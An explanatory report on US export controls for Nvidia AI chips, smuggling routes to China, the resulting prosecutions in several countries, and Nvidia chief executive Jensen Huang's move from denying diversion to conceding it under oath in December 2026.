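# AI chip smuggling to China and Nvidia's denials of diversion

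## Which AI chips the US bars from China, and how they still arrive

AI chip smuggling to China means moving restricted AI processors there without the licence US law requires, usually under false papers. The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform very large numbers of calculations at once. Developers run thousands of GPUs together to train and operate AI models. They mostly buy them already built into servers, often eight to a server. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to export the most powerful GPUs to China, and it refused those licences by default.

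Barred chips reached Chinese buyers anyway. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that they amounted to the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Nvidia said for years that it saw no evidence of diversion, in which chips sold for an allowed buyer or country end up with a barred one. In December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath that diversion had happened.

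### The threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a licence if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with neighbouring chips, which matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which matched the earlier chips' calculating speed on AI work but had slower links, so they needed no licence.

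BIS closed that gap a year later. Its October 2023 rule dropped link speed ("interconnect bandwidth") as a criterion, so calculating speed alone could bring a chip under control, according to the National Law Review. BIS also added a measure of performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the silicon. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the change addressed the workaround of using many small chips to match the power of a restricted one.

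The measure of calculating speed is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips of this kind typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score at either precision. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed for tables of numbers that are half zeros, but BIS disregards it.

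The main control covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92, according to Export Compliance Daily. A lower band covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the main threshold.

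Nvidia lists the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower band's 2,400. Dividing that by its silicon area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of roughly 2.9, also just below the relevant threshold.

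| Chip | Sum | TPP | Sale to China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | Under the thresholds, but licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Licence needed; case-by-case review possible |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Licence needed; case-by-case review possible |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 | 20,920 | Licence needed; case-by-case review possible |
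| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |

### What Nvidia may sell to China now

The H20's TPP exempted it from the licence requirement only until April 2025, when Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence for that chip too (Fortune, 2025). The government was concerned about the speed of the chip's memory and links, which TPP does not measure. Three months later the Trump administration told Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August the administration announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that no regulation yet put the plan into effect (another Fortune report, 2025).

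On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They start from a presumption of denial for more powerful chips.

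To qualify for the easier review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what US users have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen remote users of the chips, and the applicant must list any in China and seven other places. The easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States. Applications to send an H200 to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, still face the presumption of denial.

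In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China then came to $2.4 billion in a single quarter. On November 17 Kress, who was briefly standing in for Huang as chief executive, said that the shipments had stopped (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The law allows licensed sales of chips up to the level of the H200, but Nvidia had left these sales out of its forecasts.

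Knowingly exporting a controlled chip without a licence is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A separate smuggling statute carries up to 10 years. Without a criminal trial, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the deal, or a fixed statutory sum if that is larger, and it can ban a company from exporting altogether.

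### From Nvidia to the end user

Contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia sells to what its annual report calls direct customers. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, these include server makers, distributors, cloud companies, AI developers and system integrators, who assemble complete installations. Anyone who buys from a direct customer is an indirect customer.

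Nvidia knows who it bills for the first sale and where those goods are supposed to go. If the buyer is a large cloud company, it may also be the end user. But a server maker may sell to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a data-centre operator that rents the machines to someone else. After the first sale, Nvidia depends on what its customers choose to report and on any checks it makes itself. Its accounts reflect this, giving only an *estimate* that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

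Billing addresses are poor evidence for or against the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, because chips can be billed in one country and shipped to another. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, customers with invoices in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue, which could suggest that chips were reaching China through Singapore. Fortune also reported Nvidia's explanation that the goods were "almost always shipped elsewhere" and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there.

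Two California companies that bought Nvidia's most advanced chips had Chinese owners, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. Chinese ownership alone does not mean that a chip left California, but checking only a customer's address would not reveal who owns the company. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate, Huang (2026) described a global compliance team that vets sales and looks for warning signs, and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

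### Smuggling, remote access and licensed sales

Chinese developers get American computing power in several ways, which public debate tends to treat as one. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Tim Scott listing "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" together as he opened the hearing on December 3, 2026. Scott did add that companies were using them "to evade or outright violate" the controls, which are very different things.

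If a Malaysian company owns a hundred H100 servers in a Malaysian data centre and rents them over the internet to an AI developer in Beijing, that is remote access. The chips stay in Malaysia, and for most of the period since 2022 the arrangement needed no US licence, though BIS tightened the rules in November 2026. If someone flies the servers to Shenzhen without a licence, that is smuggling. In a licensed sale, an H200 goes from the United States to an approved Chinese buyer with the US government's knowledge.

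If the Malaysian owner is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the seller needed a licence before delivering the servers, even though they never went to China. According to CM Trade Law (2026), BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that this requirement had applied since November 2023. A sale that looks ordinary can therefore break the rules if the buyer's Chinese ownership is hidden.

A Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips is therefore not proof of smuggling, because its developer may have rented the chips abroad, bought them under licence, or acquired them before the rules changed. Proving smuggling requires evidence that a particular restricted chip is in China, or on its way there, without a licence.

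### The usual route

US prosecutors have repeatedly described much the same sequence. A front buyer, often a shell company outside China, orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor. The paperwork names an end user in a country where the sale is lawful. The servers go through that country or another one (transshipment) to Hong Kong or mainland China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found this pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also describes fake compliance audits, which would deceive even a seller who tried to check.

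Prosecutors rely heavily on messages because the documents look innocent. In court records quoted by Fortune (2026), one man accused of conspiring to smuggle chips allegedly told another to delete every reference to China from their paperwork to avoid drawing the US government's attention. Such claims remain allegations until a guilty plea or a verdict, and prosecuted cases are a skewed sample because they involve only people whom investigators caught.

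In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three pathways for the trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) sets out the results, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

The government records are notices of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, these institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million and enough to fill seven ordinary servers. The purchases were often part of much bigger contracts and made through suppliers without Nvidia credentials. A tender proves only that an institution wanted a chip. If a contract was awarded, a supplier also agreed to provide the chip, but neither record establishes that it arrived, or when and how it entered China. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement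 of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a state telecommunications institute that had awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor, and Shanghai Maritime University, which had only invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Nvidia could lawfully sell A800s to China until the autumn of 2023.

The same caution applies to larger collections. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traces 374 companies connected to them. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* likewise relies on the Chinese military's requests for proposals. Together they are strong evidence that demand persisted and that many intermediaries were ready to meet it, but weaker evidence of how many chips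 the military received.

Trade data give more direct evidence of the chips' movement. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. A customs entry shows which company declared which goods for which destination, but it does not identify the final operator. The 50 shipments are best read as a minimum, because a search for restricted GPUs finds only cargo that shippers described more or less truthfully.

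C4ADS used corporate records to examine the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and concluded that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Such records can show who controls a company on paper, but not whether its chips reached China. The $4.6 billion is a total of imports, not a measure of smuggling, so it should not be added to the shipments above. Kondi's judgement that the findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips is still reasonable, because the purchases span only six months and the count includes only chips that the documents name.

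In June 2023 Reuters reported that vendors in Shenzhen's electronics market were offering A100s for about $20,000 each, around double the usual price. The premium suggests that the controls had made the chips scarce but still obtainable, at least in small numbers. For a 2024 New York Times investigation, analysts at C4ADS went through more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents. They found that the buyers included organisations the US government had already blacklisted for supporting China's military. They also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and sending similar hardware onward.

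## 2024 to 2025: Nvidia's denials, the first US prosecutions, and the Singapore and Malaysia investigations

Until early 2025, most public evidence that barred Nvidia chips were reaching China came from reporters and researchers. That year, prosecutors in Singapore and the United States brought cases, while Nvidia continued to say publicly that it saw no evidence of diversion.

### Singapore's fraud case

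Singapore police, acting on an anonymous tip, carried out raids on February 26, 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. The American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to firms in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. On March 3, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. He had asked the American and Malaysian authorities to help find out, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

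Shanmugam did not say how much the case was worth, but ten days later prosecutors told a court that it involved $390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). Singapore Law Watch reported that about $250 million of that related to Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a group of technology companies. The other $140 million related to Li Ming, who police say controls a firm named Luxuriate Your Life.

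The charge was fraud because the export controls are American law, and Singapore prosecutes breaches of its own laws. Shanmugam said that his government expects companies to take other countries' export rules into account, but he described the crime as making a false statement to induce someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the buyers lied about who would use the servers or where they were going, which they can do without showing that any chips reached China. Convictions could therefore leave open whether chips were diverted there.

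Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The alleged false statements ran from November 2023 to February 2025, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). Li allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the firm would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. A seller that believed this would have expected the servers to stay where they were.

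Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026 and four companies that July. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars (US$43 million). Wei allegedly bought it with more than 38 million Singapore dollars in criminal proceeds, and now faces 11 charges. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reported that he and the Aperia companies will contest all the charges. Their lawyers said that the deals involved the rules of several countries, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account.

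On November 13, 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies where Shi held senior posts had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International, the firm that was supposed to be the end user. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, they would contain about 7,300 chips in total, though police have not published a chip count. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that five people and six companies have been charged.

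Nvidia is not a subject of the investigation, according to The Edge Singapore. Singapore's government has played down the country's part in the trade, saying that only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came there for use in data centres, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026). That figure offers little reassurance about the fraud case, because the servers involved did not stay in Singapore's data centres.

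### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

In May 2025 Nvidia was in a public dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models and a supporter of tight export controls. Anthropic had cited two smuggling incidents. In one, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people with 70 "computer display cards" packed alongside live lobsters. In the other, a woman tried to enter China with processors under a fake pregnant belly. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways.

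Both incidents happened, and customs authorities had released photographs and documents, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) pointed out. But they were poor examples for Anthropic's purpose. The woman was carrying 202 Intel processors, not Nvidia GPUs, and the "display cards" could have been gaming hardware. The incidents showed that people smuggle computer parts into China, which nobody seriously disputed, but they provided little evidence about AI servers.

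Huang made a broader claim in Taipei on May 17, telling Bloomberg News, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be "putting that in your pocket or your backpack anytime soon," and that Nvidia's customers, who know that diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying, "monitor themselves very carefully." *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that Huang had just travelled to the Middle East with President Trump, who had decided to scrap a Biden-era rule meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Huang welcomed that decision, which was easier to defend if little diversion was occurring.

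The argument from weight applies to only some of Nvidia's products. A Grace Blackwell system is a full rack with up to 72 GPUs, but the H100 and H200 are also restricted, and manufacturers mount them on boards of eight that a courier can carry by air. In the Texas case described below, smugglers had used false paperwork to move 60 such boards this way six months before Huang spoke. Weight doesn't prevent smuggling of the racks either, since companies ship heavier machinery around the world every day. In December 2026, TechSpot wrote that a server with 72 restricted Blackwell chips had reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre.

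Huang's point about customers is better, but it applies mainly to those with something to lose, such as Dell and Lenovo, which want to buy from Nvidia for years to come. A shell company set up to place a few orders does not care about its standing with Nvidia. Prosecutors in Singapore and Texas also describe the server makers as victims of lies, and a buyer can deceive even a seller that monitors itself carefully.

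Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" of diversion was weaker than a claim of "no diversion", because it could be true while smuggling went undetected. It was also easier to refute, since any real evidence would do. Geraghty (2026), in *All the Claims from Jensen Huang and Nvidia That Don't Add Up*, contrasts Huang's claim with the Singapore investigation, which was already public. The criticism is fair, although the Singapore authorities had not established that any server went to China. The procurement records and trade data that C4ADS had gathered for the New York Times in 2024 were stronger evidence. Huang could have said only that Nvidia had not traced any particular chip to a barred buyer, but his claim was much broader.

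### A billion dollars of chips, and Malaysia's permit rule

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that about $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. Nvidia responded that building a data centre from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because data centres need service and support that it provides only for authorised products. In early 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that the idea was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically."

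Nvidia's argument has some merit. A large AI cluster is hard to build and keep running, and a buyer who cannot ask the manufacturer for repairs will lose more of it to faults. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like the Texas one were unlikely to supply the clusters of a hundred thousand or more GPUs that the most advanced models require. But he added that the smaller quantities smuggled this way might still go to research institutions or to military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Smuggling could also continue even if Nvidia is right about how poorly smuggled chips perform, because a buyer with no legal alternative may accept a cluster that works badly.

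Nvidia also disputes the military use. Its spokesperson said that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that depending on American technology would make no sense. But Costello and ETO collected requests for Nvidia hardware from the Chinese military, which suggest that some of its buyers disagree.

Investigators in the Singapore case had traced the goods to Malaysia but no further. On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. A shipment from Malaysia to China may break American law without breaking Malaysian law, so local customs officers had little reason to stop one before the permit was required. To enforce the rule, officers still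 need to know what a shipment contains, and smugglers who label GPUs as ordinary computer parts are unlikely to apply for a permit.

### California: ALX Solutions

In August 2025, federal agents in California arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, who ran ALX Solutions in the Los Angeles suburb of El Monte. The company was founded shortly after the first controls took effect. Prosecutors allege the pair exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted technology to China between October 2022 and July 2025. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that the chips named in court documents include the H100.

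Investigators used export records to identify at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid ALX for the goods. Businesses in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, agents also found messages on the defendants' phones about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. The payments are perhaps stronger evidence of smuggling than the route, since freight companies handle plenty of legitimate cargo, but a seller normally expects the stated customer to pay.

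ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan, according to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. At the prices in the Texas case, those chips would have cost roughly $5 million, only part of the alleged total. Geng and Yang each face a charge of violating the Export Control Reform Act and entered no pleas at their first hearing.

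### Florida: Janford Realtor

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida announced charges against Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Ho and Li controlled a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal. Prosecutors say it was a front for buying GPUs and sending them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

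The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a scheme involving four exports. The first two allegedly delivered 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme.

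All four face charges of conspiracy, illegal export, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Ho and Raymond also face counts of money laundering. The 400 A100s would fill only 50 eight-chip servers, and the A100 was already an old model by then. But the indictment is more informative than a procurement notice or a market rumour because it alleges completed deliveries of a specific number of a specific chip.

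### Texas: Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors made the pleas public on December 8, along with charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

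That figure includes failed attempts. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The smaller number is the better one for adding up smuggling cases.

Court documents that The Wire China examined show how the scheme worked. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 boards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Each board holds eight GPUs, so the order came to 480 chips at about $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

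The second order was much larger, at $55.6 million for 300 boards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, sent Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. This time he named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the first part of the order in Atlanta in February.

The smugglers then switched to sending boards through warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with stickers bearing a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", on Gong's instructions. Investigators say that the paperwork listed the goods as "adapters" and that the boards went to Canada, probably on their way to China. Besides Hsu, a vendor in Massachusetts supplied some of the chips.

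In early May, acting on a tip, BIS agents removed a stock of GPUs from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers believed thieves had taken it. On May 20, three days after Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion, a person connected to Fortune Global offered an undercover agent $1 million for the chips' return. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect them first. The inspectors compared the relabelled boards with photographs of Nvidia's originals and were satisfied. An associate wired the ransom to a US government-controlled account, and agents detained the goods again when the smugglers arrived with three lorries to collect them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Huang knew of the operation.

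The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. Gong, charged with conspiracy to smuggle, and Yuan, charged with conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors announced the case on the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The new policy did not excuse anyone who had already exported H200s without a licence, but it made the government's position awkward.

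### What Nvidia could see

The Texas case also offers Nvidia its best defence, because from Nvidia's position the chips had only moved between American addresses. Nvidia sold them to Lenovo, a large and established customer, which sold them to a company in Houston. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale and that the buyer had falsified its identity and paperwork. Court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

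Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who has studied chip smuggling, told The Wire China that if Nvidia did perfect checks but a server builder failed to do its own, Nvidia would not be to blame. He thought the harder question was whether Lenovo should have checked more. That question is reasonable because it is unusual for an unfamiliar company to want 2,400 of the world's most sought-after chips, and a phone call to the supposed end user might have exposed the lie.

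Nvidia's refusal to service restricted products makes a smuggled chip less valuable, but only after it has arrived. The company also says it will act with its partners if it learns of an illegal shipment. But if it cannot see most resales, its failure to find diversion is weak evidence that none is taking place. Nvidia can be excused for missing Hao Global's shipments because of these limits, but Huang should have been more cautious in Taipei for the same reason.

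An Nvidia spokesperson answered The Wire China's questions about the Texas case after a defendant had pleaded guilty. The spokesperson called smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", which is different from saying there was no evidence of it.

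## 2026: larger cases, the Megaspeed investigation and Huang's reversal under oath

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men in a smuggling case about three times the size of the one in Texas. All three had ties to the server maker Supermicro, which one of them co-founded. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

### The Supermicro case

A single firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors allege that about $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. 3DTested, a technology site, wrote that the men were charged with smuggling the whole $2.5 billion, but that figure counts every server the firm bought. The $510 million is the safer figure for diversion, and is still ten times what prosecutors think reached China in the Texas case. The accused also allegedly used fake equipment to deceive inspectors. If so,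 even a visit to a data centre may not establish where the chips are.

The shipments allegedly took place within weeks of May 17, 2025, when Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion. The charges undercut his argument that Nvidia's customers monitor themselves carefully, because prosecutors were accusing a founder of a server maker rather than a buyer who had lied to one.

On March 23, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials and influenced their decision to license sales to China. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) mentioned a photograph of the co-founder near Huang at an Nvidia conference the week before. The photograph proves little, since customers attend such events. The senators' better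 argument, which Nellis quoted for Reuters, was that Huang's statements were "not simply wrong in hindsight", because press reports at the time had contradicted them. They also urged Lutnick to pause or reconsider all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

The senators were right about the press reports, but it is less clear that Huang misled the Commerce Department. Its investigators had been looking into Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's large customers, since 2024, so an official there would have had to ignore the department's own work to rely on Huang's remarks. President Trump and his staff may have known less than the department did.

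In June the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter with questions for Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and its audit committee chair, Brooke Seawell, about the company's compliance and the accuracy of its public statements on diversion. The letter presented Huang's denial alongside the Justice Department's cases, including the one involving $510 million in servers.

### Taiwan and Earthmade

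Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in August 2026 over 130 servers built with the B300, a newer relative of the B200. The charge against the manager matters more than the size of the case. At eight GPUs per server, the servers would hold 1,040 chips, fewer than half the number in the second Texas order.

Nvidia's defence in the Texas case was that it could not see what happened to its chips after the first sale. That defence is harder to use when one of the accused works for Nvidia. But an employee can take part in a scheme without the compliance department knowing, so even a conviction would not prove that Huang knew about it. The Earthmade case followed in October 2026 and involved about $300 million in alleged smuggling.

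### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia dealt with it as a partner, so its case is more useful than the criminal cases for judging what Nvidia knew. A cloud company can lawfully rent chips to Chinese customers, so to show a violation, investigators would need to find that chips had physically gone to China or that Megaspeed had hidden Chinese ownership.

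The US Commerce and Justice Departments described the history of their Megaspeed inquiry in a joint statement on November 16, 2026 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. The same month, US agents and Singapore police checked in person how Megaspeed was using its chips and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

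The departments rarely comment on open investigations but said they were commenting on this one in the public interest. They did not say what the check had found. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025.

Singapore ran its own inquiry, similar to the Aperia case, into suspected false declarations over server purchases. The Straits Times reports that police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. Singapore has also barred her from returning. Investigations into the company and six other people continue. The police finding on Huang did not address whether anyone had broken American export law.

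### What Nvidia knew, and when

Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he first learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). So when he spoke in Taipei in May 2025, he already knew that the government suspected a large customer of diverting chips. The request for Nvidia's records came that same month, but the departments did not give the exact date, so it may have arrived after he spoke.

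Huang had no access to the investigators' files, so he could not know whether they contained evidence of diversion. An open investigation is not itself such evidence, and he may have thought the suspicion was mistaken.

The "no sell" listing came within weeks of the Taipei remarks. Huang also testified that at some point after 2024, Nvidia learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. The listing suggests that Nvidia had doubts serious enough to give up a very large buyer. It does not establish that Nvidia believed Megaspeed was smuggling, because a careful company may stop selling over doubts that later prove unfounded.

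Nvidia said none of this publicly. A month after the listing, and again in early 2026, it dismissed the idea of data centres built from smuggled products. NPR reports that Huang first spoke publicly of Nvidia's concerns about Megaspeed on December 3, 2026, almost 18 months after the listing. A company can have good reasons to stay silent during an investigation, such as not alerting suspects, but they do not explain why Nvidia kept telling the public that large-scale smuggling made no sense.

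### The Commerce Department's handling of smuggling cases

Reports in autumn 2026 accused Commerce officials of impeding smuggling inquiries. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, gave the most specific account of the Megaspeed case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises it. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel allegedly contacted the investigators directly and told them he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request.

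The Commerce Department replied that it had acted "strictly by the book." The reported events were not necessarily improper. Companies usually answer requests for records through their lawyers, and a case that may lead to criminal charges must eventually go to the Justice Department. But if the account is right, the lawyer for a company with an interest in the outcome approached investigators with their superior's approval, and they could easily have taken that as pressure, whether or not Kessler meant it that way.

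*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent to Nvidia, because they would show what the government had told the company. Lutnick has said he will testify on December 17. CBS News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* that the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

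### What Huang conceded

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him later that month, after Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

On December 1, leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, gave the first account of Huang's concession in *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). Meeks wrote that Huang "now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China", and that this had not been Huang's view when he made his earlier denials.

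It is hard to check when he did so. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Huang said he regularly deletes his text messages but promised to keep future messages with the president and senior officials. The committee chairmen released the 253-page transcript three days later, and Ruwitch (2026) counted 138 times that Huang said "I do not recall."

He was more direct before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, when he said with regret that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." These were computers that other companies build and sell, and he told senators that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. He also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send them to China, CBS News reported. That would mean the smuggling happens further down the chain, but the Supermicro charges cast doubt on his claim.

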